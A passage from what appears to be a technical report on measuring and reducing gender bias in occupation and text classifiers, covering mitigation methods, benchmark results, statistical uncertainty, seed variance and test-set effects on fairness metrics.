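The gap sizes aren't comparable across studies, because the studies average them differently and Prost and colleagues also divided the data differently. But in each study, scrubbing removed roughly a quarter to a third of the gap and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

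Removing names and pronouns from biographies leaves most of an occupation classifier's gender gap in place, since the remaining text still contains many clues to gender. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' tests, the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on how the text was represented.

A classifier trained on scrubbed text also needs scrubbed text when it is used. De-Arteaga and colleagues gave biographies containing "she" to a network trained on scrubbed text, and the word received more attention weight than it did in a network trained on the full text. The word embeddings had already placed "she" near other words associated with women. A company that scrubs its training data but not the CVs it later receives could therefore make its classifier more sensitive to pronouns.

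#### A control with random words

Panda and colleagues ran a control that most studies lack, replacing a random 30% of all words with a blank marker. The gap fell from 14.5 to 11.0 points, almost as much as with scrubbing. Hiding any words may keep a classifier from depending too heavily on a few strong clues, so much of the improvement from scrubbing may have little to do with gender words specifically, though random masking also hides some of those. They also report that the experiments used biographies with names and pronouns already removed, so it is unclear what scrubbing still had to delete.

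Their own method, D-Bias, goes further and masks proxies. It scores how closely each word w is tied to a set of pronouns a:

nPMI(w, a) = log[p(w, a) / (p(w) × p(a))] / −log p(w, a)

Here p(w) is the share of biographies containing the word w, and p(w, a) is the share containing both w and a. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. If "husband" appears in 2% of biographies, female pronouns in 46%, and both in 1.8%, the score for "husband" is 0.17. D-Bias masks every word that scores above a threshold, which Panda and colleagues chose by validation accuracy. The gap fell to 8.8 points and accuracy to 84.4%. For the occupation "model", the gap fell from about 36 points to about 12.

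#### Repairs that don't reach the classifier

Some methods are meant to remove bias before training begins. Prost and colleagues tested a well-known method for debiasing word embeddings. It finds a direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes it from words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles, but not from gendered words such as "she". On the biographies, the method raised the mean gap from 9.1 to 11.9 points.

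They think the slight gender associations of neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography, had been obscuring the clear signal from the pronouns. In their view, removing those associations made the pronouns easier to detect. When they removed the gender direction from every word and also gave paired words such as "he" and "she" the same embedding, the gap fell to 6.9 points and accuracy hardly changed.

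Gupta and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 partly on sentences with the gender words swapped, then had the models continue sentences about various professions. For each profession, they divided the smaller of the male and female continuation counts by the larger, so that 1 means perfect balance. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.90 for DistilGPT-2. But when they used the debiased DistilGPT-2 to classify biographies, its gap was 10.2 points, compared with 10.0 without debiasing. The fairer text generation didn't carry over because they had kept the language model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. A vendor's evidence that a language model writes in a balanced way therefore can't replace testing the classifier built on it.

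### Balancing the training data

Instead of changing the texts, an engineer can change how many there are from each group, or how much each one counts. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, list 7,521 men and 1,308 women among the surgeons in the training data. Downsampling discards men until the numbers match. Reweighting keeps everyone but gives each biography a weight that depends on its class c and group g:

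weight(c, g) ∝ 1 / P(class = c, group = g)

Each female surgeon then counts 5.75 times as much as each male one.

Small groups cause problems for both methods. The version of downsampling that Han and colleagues tested also preserves each occupation's share of the data, so the most imbalanced occupation limits how much data can be kept from the others. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so a balanced set can include at most 366 dietitians, or 14% of them. Every other occupation must then shrink to 14% too, unless the engineer duplicates some biographies. Reweighting avoids this loss but can produce extreme weights. With 88 female rappers and 42,130 male professors, one female rapper's biography would count as much as those of 479 male professors, and any oddity in those 88 biographies would have a large effect.

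Balancing still gives good results. In the FairLib benchmark, one form of it reduced the gap on the biographies from 14.9 to 9.5 points and raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.8%. Chen and colleagues' reweighting also reduced the RMS gap by more than a third with almost no loss of accuracy. But balanced data doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments with the dialect tweets, an ordinary classifier trained on perfectly balanced data was less fair than one trained on slightly unbalanced data, possibly because the encoder already handled one dialect better than the other.

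### Whether a method's ranking holds on other data

The FairLib benchmark covers both the dialect tweets and the biographies, and the same method can do well on one and badly on the other.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 38.8 | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| Balancing | 75.4% | 12.3 | 83.8% | 9.5 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6% | 10.7 | 81.7% | 9.3 |
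| Adversarial training with task labels | 75.0% | 9.1 | 81.9% | 11.0 |
| Contrastive training | 75.7% | 12.2 | 82.1% | 15.7 |
| Equalising training error (EO-CLA) | 75.3% | 10.8 | 81.8% | 11.1 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 82.3% | 11.4 |

Adversarial training trains the encoder to produce representations from which the protected attribute is hard to predict, and contrastive training trains it to produce similar representations for chosen texts. Contrastive training cut the gap on the tweets by more than two thirds but slightly increased it on the biographies.

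Every method in the table raised accuracy on the tweets, but only balancing clearly did so on the biographies. The test sets probably explain this difference. In the training tweets, 80% of the positive ones are in African-American English and 80% of the negative ones are in Standard American English, so a classifier can learn to use dialect to predict sentiment. The test tweets have equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment, so a classifier that stops relying on dialect makes fewer mistakes on them. In the biographies, the test set has the same gender imbalances as the training set, so guessing "nurse" more readily for women still helps accuracy, and a method that prevents this may lower it. Whether bias mitigation appears to reduce accuracy therefore depends partly on the makeup of the test set.

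Han and colleagues studied this more systematically. They took eight mitigation methods and changed the mix of the training data while keeping the test data fixed. The mix came from a simple formula:

P′ = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the original distribution, Q is a balanced one, and α ranges from 0 to 2. The share of nurses who are women is about 90% in the original data, 50% at α = 1, and 10% at α = 2, which reverses the stereotype.

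No method was best in every setting. When positive tweets greatly outnumbered negative ones, reweighting and a variant of EO-CLA that equalises training error across all classes and groups together gave the best results. For the biographies, adversarial training was the fairest approach when only the gender mix within occupations varied, but the EO-CLA variant did best when the sizes of the occupations varied too. FairBatch, which adjusts how often it samples each group during training, stopped with an error once the smallest groups had almost no examples left.

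The third task was to predict how positive human raters would find a Facebook post, on a scale from 1 to 9. INLP did best here, though it had done poorly on the tweets. It raised the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.63 to 0.70 and narrowed the gap in correlation between men and women. Reweighting hardly changed either. Han and colleagues suspect that the more complex methods overfitted this small dataset, learning its quirks.

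These experiments used two groups at a time and fixed encoders, so the results may not hold when an engineer fine-tunes a whole language model. Still, they give a company good reason to test two or three methods on data that matches its own mix of classes and groups, instead of adopting the top method from a published benchmark.

### Gaps closed by making the classifier worse

A gap can shrink because results get worse for the better-served group, as in the earlier example of surgeons. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues reported the TPR for men and women in all 28 occupations. The clearest cases come from a method based on Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion.

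| Occupation | TPR, men | TPR, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 62.4% → 40.2% | 36.1% → 36.9% | 26.2 → 3.3 |
| Nurse | 70.4% → 69.9% | 80.5% → 69.9% | 10.1 → 0.2 |
| Teacher | 45.4% → 34.5% | 59.0% → 36.7% | 13.6 → 2.1 |
| DJ | 75.5% → 67.3% | 46.3% → 57.5% | 29.3 → 9.8 |
| Psychologist | 62.3% → 73.7% | 65.3% → 48.4% | 3.0 → 25.3 |

The gap between male and female surgeons almost disappeared, but women gained less than one point and men lost 22. The classifier did worse on both male and female teachers. Only the result for DJs is close to what most people would hope for, with a large gain for women and a smaller loss for men. Among psychologists, the method turned a small gap into a large one.

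The gap in true positive rate between men and women shrank in 17 of the 28 occupations. In nine of those, the rate fell for both groups. In the other eight, it rose for the group that had started with the lower rate and fell for the other group.

Over the whole dataset, this method reduced the RMS gap from 15.7 to 12.0 points. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 72.8%, and the TPR fell by more than seven points for both women and men. INLP reached almost the same gap, 12.1 points, while losing only 1.8 points of accuracy. So most of the first method's drop in performance came from the method itself and was not needed to narrow the gap.

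The other two methods in the study were adding gender-swapped copies of the biographies and training separate classifiers for men and women. Their overall losses were under 0.2 points, which is too little to call harm, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that reducing bias harmed all groups. The separate classifiers also barely changed the gap.

#### A rule against harm

Zhu and colleagues propose that a mitigation method should substantially reduce the gap between groups without leaving the group that did worse before mitigation any worse off. A stricter version of this criterion also requires that the other group do no worse. None of the four methods met even the basic version in more than half of the occupations.

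The rule would have flagged the results for nurses and teachers. The result for surgeons would have passed the basic form of the rule, since women gained slightly, but failed the strict form. The rule isn't enough to rank methods, because the separate classifiers scored best overall largely by changing so little. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe it as an entry test. They also write that INLP widened the gap in more than a third of occupations, but the figure in their table is 14%, which matches the detailed results better.

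#### What defenders of equal error rates could answer

Lowering the TPR for men can help women when places are limited. Suppose there are 1,000 surgeons and 146 are women, the same proportion as in the original test set of Bias in Bios. At the rates above, the unmitigated classifier finds about 533 men and 53 women, and the mitigated one finds 343 men and 54 women. Women's share of the surgeons found rises from 9.0% to 13.6%. If a hospital then interviews 50 of the surgeons found, chosen at random, a female surgeon's chance of an interview rises from 3.1% to 4.7%, while a male surgeon's falls only from 5.3% to 5.1%. The hospital interviews 50 people either way, so lowering the TPR for men only reduces their earlier advantage.

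The answer fails when the benefit isn't scarce. In Zhu and colleagues' own example, a hospital shows a job advertisement to everyone the classifier identifies as a surgeon. About 190 men would no longer see the advertisement, and one additional woman would see it. For nurses and teachers, some men and some women would miss out and nobody would benefit.

Hardt and colleagues defend equal TPRs differently, arguing that the requirement shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the company, which then has a reason to collect better data. This is plausible if missing good candidates hurts the company and the company can improve its classifier. It is less convincing for a website whose users bear the burden of its mistakes.

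The two sides disagree about what the classifier's decisions are for. A gap alone can't show which side is right, or even distinguish the DJs from the teachers.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues' method, published in 2025, trains a new representation R of each text that should predict the label Y but be unrelated to the attribute A. Leaving out a term that keeps the numbers in a standard range, training minimises

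−α × V(R, Y) + (1 − α) × V(R, A)

V is the distance covariance, a measure of dependence that equals zero only when two variables are independent. Raising α towards 1 favours accuracy over fairness. The table shows their results on scrubbed biographies with α set to 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 16.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 80.4% | 12.7 |
| SUP, which subtracts gender information from the representation | 79.3% | 15.7 |
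| INLP | 74.3% | 7.9 |
| Adversarial training with several adversaries | 60.2% | 6.1 |

The new method clearly beats SUP, but the table can't show whether it beats INLP, because INLP has a smaller gap but lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also plot their method's results for α from 0.05 to 1, which allows a better comparison. The very low accuracy of adversarial training suggests an extreme setting or poor tuning, since adversarial methods kept about 82% accuracy in the FairLib benchmark.

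Zhou and colleagues used the standard data split and the usual RMS formula, so their scores can be set beside older ones. Simple balancing in FairLib reached a smaller gap (9.5 points) and higher accuracy (83.8%) than the new method. However, FairLib's classifier was already 1.2 points more accurate before mitigation, and its gap was 1.4 points smaller. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that balancing is better, but it is a reason to include balancing in the next test of the new method.

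The methods so far require data on each person's group, at least during training, and many companies don't have it. Shao and colleagues replaced this data with the short descriptions that Stack Exchange users write about themselves. Their 2026 method, H-SAL, represents each answer and its author's description as lists of numbers and calculates how the two vary together. It then removes the 50 directions in the answers' representations that are most closely tied to the descriptions. A description may mention a city, an employer or a native language, so these directions can carry information about several attributes.

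On questions about programming, H-SAL reduced the gap between countries from 11.5 to 2.0 points, and accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. A version that used country labels reduced the gap to 3.4 points, with 66.8% accuracy. Removing 50 random directions left the gap at 10.8 points, so the choice of directions mattered. H-SAL's gap may be smaller than that of the version with labels partly because H-SAL usually removed more directions.

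The results were weaker elsewhere. On mathematics questions, the gap between countries fell from 9.7 to 4.2 points, while accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the classifier lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. On questions about English, the gap barely changed. On the programming questions, H-SAL increased the gap between genders from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

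These scores can't be compared with those for Bias in Bios because the task, the groups and the gap formula all differ. H-SAL needs no group labels for mitigation, but Shao and colleagues needed them to measure the gaps. A company that uses such a method still needs group labels for a test set to know whether the gap has shrunk or grown.

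## Checking that a change in the gap is not noise or an effect of the test set

When a gap falls from 11 points to 9 after mitigation, the cause may be the method, a few unusual biographies in the test set, or chance differences between training runs. Some measures of bias also change with the mix of men and women in the test set, even when the classifier stays the same.

### How uncertain a single gap is

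Suppose a test set has 35 women and 317 men in one occupation, which is close to the numbers of female and male rappers in the Bias in Bios test set. Suppose also that the classifier recognises 70% of each in the long run, so the true gap is zero. On this test set it might still find 22 of the 35 women, or 28 of them, purely by chance. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this variation. For a TPR gap between n₁ women and n₂ men, it is

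SE = √(TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)/n₂)

which here gives √(0.21/35 + 0.21/317) = 0.082. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 16 percentage points. An observed gap of 10 points in this occupation would therefore be weak evidence of bias.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Doubling the number of men would narrow the interval only from 16 points to 15.6, while doubling the number of women would narrow it to about 12. A tester who calculates intervals for all 28 occupations should expect one or two to exclude zero by chance, even if every true gap is zero.

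The formula is unreliable when the counts are very small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's rate of favourable decisions with everyone else's. It uses a standard interval only if both sides have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. Otherwise, it starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates on the observed counts, and draws many sets of rates from the resulting distribution. The interval covers the middle 95% of the gaps in those draws. If the same rule applied to TPRs, the 35 women would need this second method, because the classifier misses only about ten of them.

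Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before a test can show that the group is at a disadvantage. A non-significant gap in a small group is therefore not evidence of equal treatment.

Comparing two classifiers on the same people gives a more precise result than two separate intervals suggest. Suppose the original classifier finds 24 of the 35 women, and the mitigated one finds the same 24 and three more, so the women's TPR rises by 8.6 points. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval of 21 points either side of that rise. Counting only the women whose prediction changed narrows it to about 9 points either side, which only just includes zero, so the test still doesn't establish a rise.

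### How much data a bias claim needs

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, derives intervals that don't rely on the usual approximation. They use Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often an average can stray far from its true value:

P(|estimated gap − true gap| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)))

Here n is the number of examples, C is the largest possible loss from an error, γ is the smaller group's share of the examples, and σ² is the variance of each example's contribution to the gap. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives half the width of a 95% interval.

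Ethayarajh calculates how large a gap must be to show bias on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that tests whether a program links a pronoun to the right person. With that many sentences, a program must be at least 9.75 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't before a tester can call it biased with 95% confidence. If the difference were 5 points, the tester would need 11,903 sentences.

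These numbers are probably too pessimistic. They are based on the highest possible variance, which would occur only if the program got every sentence wrong. With an error rate of 30%, the same formula requires about 3,600 sentences. The ordinary standard error requires about 1,300, or roughly twice that to detect a true 5-point gap four times out of five. In Ethayarajh's check on real data, the 95% intervals contained the true value every time, which also suggests that they are wider than necessary. For the 35 women and 317 men, the bound gives about 30 points either way instead of 16. The bound suits a tester who needs a guarantee, but most datasets can support somewhat stronger claims than it allows.

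### Why a fair classifier has an RMS gap above zero

Because the RMS gap squares each gap, chance errors in either direction add to it instead of cancelling out. On average,

mean of squared observed gaps = mean of squared true gaps + mean of squared standard errors

If three occupations have no true gaps and their measured gaps have standard errors of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, the expected mean of the squared measured gaps is (0.0064 + 0.0009 + 0.0001) / 3 ≈ 0.0025. The RMS gap would therefore be about 5 percentage points even though the classifier treats men and women equally.

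Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects many summaries of group differences, including the range and the mean absolute deviation. They correct the variance across groups by subtracting the mean squared standard error. The same subtraction works for the RMS gap:

corrected RMS gap = √(mean of squared gaps − mean of squared standard errors)

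To correct the observed RMS gap for noise, the tester subtracts the square of the noise from the square of the gap, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and takes the square root. An observed gap of 7 points with 5 points of noise becomes √(49 − 25) = 4.9 points.

Without the correction, noise can make a mitigation method look less effective than it is. If mitigation reduces the true RMS gap from 15 points to 5, and the noise is 5 points both times, the observed gap falls only from 15.8 to 7.1. The same classifier will also tend to have a larger observed RMS gap on a smaller test set, which is another reason not to compare scores from different versions of Bias in Bios.

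#### Intervals for the RMS gap

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The tester draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with some examples repeated and others left out, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This method fails for measures like the RMS gap because the original test set already contains noise and each new draw adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the usual correction from each draw. They tested this by counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups.

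| Groups' true performance | Group sizes | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups truly performed equally, the uncorrected intervals indicated a disparity every time. On real data, the uncorrected intervals for a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 showed differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

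### Two hundred classifiers on samples of Bias in Bios

Companies often have far less data than the full set of biographies. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. Each sample kept the original mix of genders and occupations. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%.

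Most classifiers trained on samples of 10,000 or 20,000 recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but some did the reverse, so even the direction of the bias was uncertain in these smaller samples. This is unsurprising because a sample of 10,000 contains only 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set. The average gap also changed with the sample size. In one comparison of the metrics, Jourdan and colleagues had to leave out 15 of the 28 occupations because, for each, at least one sample produced no predictions of that occupation for one of the genders.

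One study measured three gaps for each occupation: the TPR gap, the difference in the share of each gender assigned to the occupation, and the gap in precision (the share of people assigned to an occupation who belong to it). The difference in the share assigned varied least between samples, so the study recommends it for small datasets. However, only about 1% of the women and 5% of the men in the dataset are surgeons, for example, and rates that low can't vary by many percentage points. The difference in the share assigned is also a demographic parity gap, which even a perfect classifier would have on this dataset, so it can't replace the TPR gap.

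### Training the same classifier again

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines those choices, so changing it produces a slightly different classifier from the same data and settings.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained toxicity filters with different seeds and measured the gap in TPR and in FPR between texts that mention religion and other texts, taking the larger of the two. For one model, DeBERTa-large, this gap ranged from 11 to 30 points on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, while accuracy (averaged over toxic and harmless posts) stayed between 79% and 80%. A researcher who trained that model once without mitigation and once with it could therefore have seen the gap shrink by 19 points even if the mitigation had no effect. On the much larger Civil Comments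 data, changing the seed moved the gap by at most about 5 points.

The order of the training examples seems to be the main cause of variation in the gap between training runs. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict people's incomes. When they changed only the network's starting values, the gap between men and women varied little. When they changed only the order of the examples, it varied about as much as when they changed both. The last examples seen in training strongly influence the final classifier, and predictions for the smaller group shift most easily. The variation persisted with established mitigation methods.

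Ganesh and colleagues also found that choosing the data order in the last pass through the training data could change the gap as much as existing mitigation methods do. Someone could misuse this to make a classifier look fair. The gap also varies between passes within a single training run, and they suggest measuring that variation instead when training the model repeatedly takes too much compute. Their evidence comes from tables of personal data and from photographs, so a tester should check that this substitute works for a text classifier before relying on it.

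#### Why a larger test set doesn't solve this

Test-set intervals and repeated training measure different kinds of uncertainty. The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained the same system with six seeds. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between runs, while the test-set interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Enlarging a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for the gap between accents nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds. Checking accuracy on speech like the training data would not have revealed the unusual runs, because error rates there differed by only 0.04 points.

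Ginjala and colleagues suggest interpreting a difference between the gaps of two systems, each trained once, only if it exceeds 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across seeds. (The 2.77 is 1.96 × √2, because both systems vary.) Averaging k runs of each system divides this threshold by √k. If σ is 1 point, the gaps from two single runs must differ by more than 2.8 points, but averages of five runs each need to differ by only 1.2. The researchers warn that six runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and that σ changed with the amount of training data, so testers can't use a value from another study.

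The number of seeds a tester needs depends on the claim. A company checking whether its trained CV screener is biased needs only a test-set interval, because it will use only that classifier. A researcher who says that a method reduces bias also needs several training runs. The results of some methods vary little with the seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests a method that changes a finished model's predictions in an early-warning system for students. The error rates by gender and by residency did not change across 20 seeds.

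### What happens when the test set changes

Orgad and Belinkov used the language model RoBERTa to train one classifier on Bias in Bios, then scored it on the original test set and two balanced versions. They made one version by oversampling, which meant repeating biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation until there were equal numbers of men and women. They made the other by subsampling, which meant discarding biographies of the more common gender instead.

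| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum over occupations | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision gap, correlation with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum over occupations | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
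| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR and FPR results were almost the same on the balanced test sets as on the original, but the correlation for precision changed sign. The classifier's precision tended to favour women in mostly female occupations on the original set, but men in those occupations on the balanced sets.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier correctly identifies 85% of female nurses and 75% of male nurses. The test set also includes 5,000 women and 5,000 men who are not nurses, and the classifier wrongly labels 1% of these women and 0.2% of these men as nurses.

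| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses in the original test set | 900 | 100 |
| Correctly labelled as nurses | 765 | 75 |
| Wrongly labelled as nurses | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 765/815 = 94% | 75/85 = 88% |
| Nurses in the subsampled test set | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly labelled as nurses | 85 | 75 |
| Wrongly labelled as nurses | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 85/135 = 63% | 75/85 = 88% |

The classifier labels women as nurses too readily. When most nurses in the test set are women, these labels are usually right. Balancing the test set removes most of the female nurses but leaves all the mistakes, so precision for women falls. TPR and FPR don't change because each is a rate within one gender and one true category, so the number of people in that category cancels out. Precision is calculated over nurses and non-nurses together, so it depends on how many there are of each.

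The last three measures in the results compare whole distributions. Independence compares the mix of predictions for men and women, as demographic parity does. It fell almost to zero because balancing gave the two genders the same mix of jobs. Sufficiency compares the true jobs of men and women who received the same prediction, so it depends on group proportions for the same reason precision does.

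The fall of about 90% in the separation score is more surprising, because separation corresponds to equalized odds, which shouldn't depend on how many men and women a test set contains. The formula is probably part of the reason. Orgad and Belinkov compare each gender's predictions with those for everyone in the occupation. When an occupation is unbalanced, the overall mix of predictions is close to the majority gender's. Comparing men directly with women would avoid this problem.

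#### Two balanced test sets can disagree

Sufficiency fell to 0.74 on the oversampled set but rose to 9.15 on the subsampled one, although both have equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The sets differ in the sizes of their occupations. An occupation with 35 women and 317 men has 634 biographies after oversampling and 70 after subsampling. Subsampling shrinks the most unbalanced occupations the most and leaves some with very little data, which makes measures like sufficiency noisy. This probably explains much of the difference, though the published results don't separate the two effects.

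Oversampling also makes the results look more certain than they are. It repeats each of the 35 women about nine times, and a program that counts the copies as different people would report an interval of 7 points either way for the TPR gap, when the real uncertainty is still 16 points. Subsampling widens the interval to about 21 points because it discards most of the men. A tester can avoid both problems by calculating the intervals from the original biographies and using weights to balance the groups.

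Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, since a measure of a model's bias should not depend on imbalances in the data. But the original mix is more informative for someone who will use the predictions. If a recruiter searches for nurses in a population where most nurses are women, the 94% precision is the relevant figure. Reporting both results shows how much of a gap comes from the classifier's error rates and how much from the mix of people in the test set.

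### How the choice of metric can favour a method

Orgad and Belinkov surveyed 36 papers on reducing gender bias. Those that measured a model's behaviour on a task typically used three or fewer metrics to do so, usually without explaining the choice. Only two papers used six or more.

Researchers have ample opportunity to choose metrics that make their method look good, though a survey of published metrics can't show whether any did. If a method has no effect and a researcher tests nine independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant change is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The real chance is lower because bias metrics are correlated, but it rises if the researcher can also choose among several seeds and test sets.

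Even without noise, a paper can reach opposite conclusions depending on which of two reasonable metrics it reports. Jourdan and colleagues replaced the gender words in the biographies with those of one gender and gave everyone the first name Camille. The classifier then labelled more women as surgeons. Both the TPR gap and the precision gap for surgeons had favoured men, and the change made the TPR gap smaller but the precision gap larger. For physicians, where both gaps had favoured women, the TPR gap grew and the precision gap shrank.

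### A procedure for a before-and-after test

1. Before training, write down the main metric, the harm it represents, and the smallest change that would matter in practice. List any other metrics and report all of them.
2. Check how many people of each gender the test set has in each class, and calculate the smallest gap it could detect. Mark the classes that are too small.
3. Train the original and the mitigated classifier with the same set of seeds, at least five if possible, and report the average and the spread. Don't choose the best run.
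4. Calculate an interval for the change in the gap by resampling the test examples and scoring both classifiers on each resample. Correct RMS gaps for noise.
5. Score both classifiers on the original test set and on a balanced version, using weights if possible.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) followed much of this procedure in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They tested a method meant to weaken stereotypes in a model that predicts which human rights articles a court case involves. They set out their hypotheses in advance, decided that only a fall of at least 5 points in the demographic parity gap would count as a practical improvement, and trained every version with the same five seeds. As a control, they used the same training penalty with shuffled word pairs.

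The method did not reduce the gaps between groups, and neither did the control. A single run with a freely chosen metric could easily have suggested otherwise. The result doesn't prove that the method never works, since the test set has only 1,000 cases and five of them involve Article 9, on freedom of religion. El Kacemi and colleagues planned for such small classes by marking the fairness results for those classes as unreliable.

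## Why equal error rates do not show that the attribute is unused

A classifier may use gender even if a tester with unlimited data finds that its error rates are exactly the same for women and men. It uses gender if changing only the gender information in its input would change some of its predictions. Some classifiers do this heavily and still have no gap in error rates. A large gap doesn't show that a classifier uses gender either, because some classifiers have one without using gender at all.

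Hardt and colleagues call error-rate tests "oblivious" because the tests use only labels, groups and predictions, and don't take into account which features the classifier used or what those features mean. They recommend error rates for finding possible problems and warn against treating equal rates as "proof of fairness".

### Effects that cancel out

Suppose an occupation classifier receives the biographies of 100 female and 100 male surgeons. In each group, half write about operating on children and half about trauma (serious injuries). The rates below are invented.

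| Topic | TPR, women | TPR, men |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 90% |
| Trauma | 90% | 50% |
| All surgeons | 70% | 70% |

The TPR gap is zero, but the classifier's predictions for these surgeons depend heavily on gender. Assume that the biographies of women and men who write about the same topic differ only in their gendered words. The classifier would recognise 90% of the surgeons who write about children if all their biographies used male words, but only 50% if they all used female words. Switching the words from male to female would therefore change the prediction for at least 40% of these surgeons. The same is true of the surgeons who write about trauma, with the genders reversed.

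A swap test would reveal this if the tester counted the predictions that changed. Chen and colleagues' causal gap would not, because it compares average TPRs, which are 70% with either set of words.

The same thing can happen with two protected attributes. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and White women. If race and gender are unrelated and evenly split, and neither is related to the true label, the classifier accepts half of the qualified people of each gender and of each race. Testing for gender or race alone shows no gap, yet the classifier rejects every qualified Black woman. Milder versions occur in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reweighting, adversarial training and post-processing often equalise results for each attribute separately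 but leave substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

A tester can look for hidden gaps by dividing people into smaller groups. Splitting the surgeons by topic would have revealed two gaps of 40 points. But the tester has to think of the right split, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a large gap is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often find one on real data. A tester also can't require equal results for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier fails completely on the group of people it misclassified.

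Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a more general limit. A fairness criterion usually compares an average for one group with the same average for another. If the data for the two groups differ at all, satisfying every criterion on a finite list still leaves some other criterion violated. The theorem also applies to comparisons within a true category, such as error rates. The violated criterion could concern something harmless, such as male and female surgeons mentioning different hobbies, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular classifier mistreats anyone. But it does mean that passing a longer list of tests can't prove that no differences between the groups remain.

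### Closing the gap by using gender

Some mitigation methods equalise error rates precisely by making decisions depend on the protected attribute. The clearest example is the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a finished classifier in three steps:

1. For each group, calculate the TPR and FPR at every possible threshold.
2. For equal opportunity, choose one threshold per group so that the TPRs match. Many pairs of thresholds do this, so pick the pair whose mistakes cost least.
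3. For equalized odds, the FPRs must match too, which one threshold per group often can't achieve. In that case, give a group two thresholds. Accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and decide at random for those in between.

From then on, the method needs only each new applicant's score and group. If it sets the threshold at 0.50 for women and 0.60 for men, it accepts a woman whose CV scores 0.55 and rejects a man with the same score.

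The method can also work from yes-or-no decisions. The CV screener in the first example accepted 60% of qualified women, 80% of qualified men, and 10% of unqualified applicants of either gender. To reach equalized odds, the method can leave the decisions about women alone and change some of those about men at random. It keeps 74.3% of the men whom the screener accepted, and accepts 2.9% of those whom it rejected. The rates for men are then

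TPR = 0.80 × 0.743 + 0.20 × 0.029 = 0.60

FPR = 0.10 × 0.743 + 0.90 × 0.029 = 0.10

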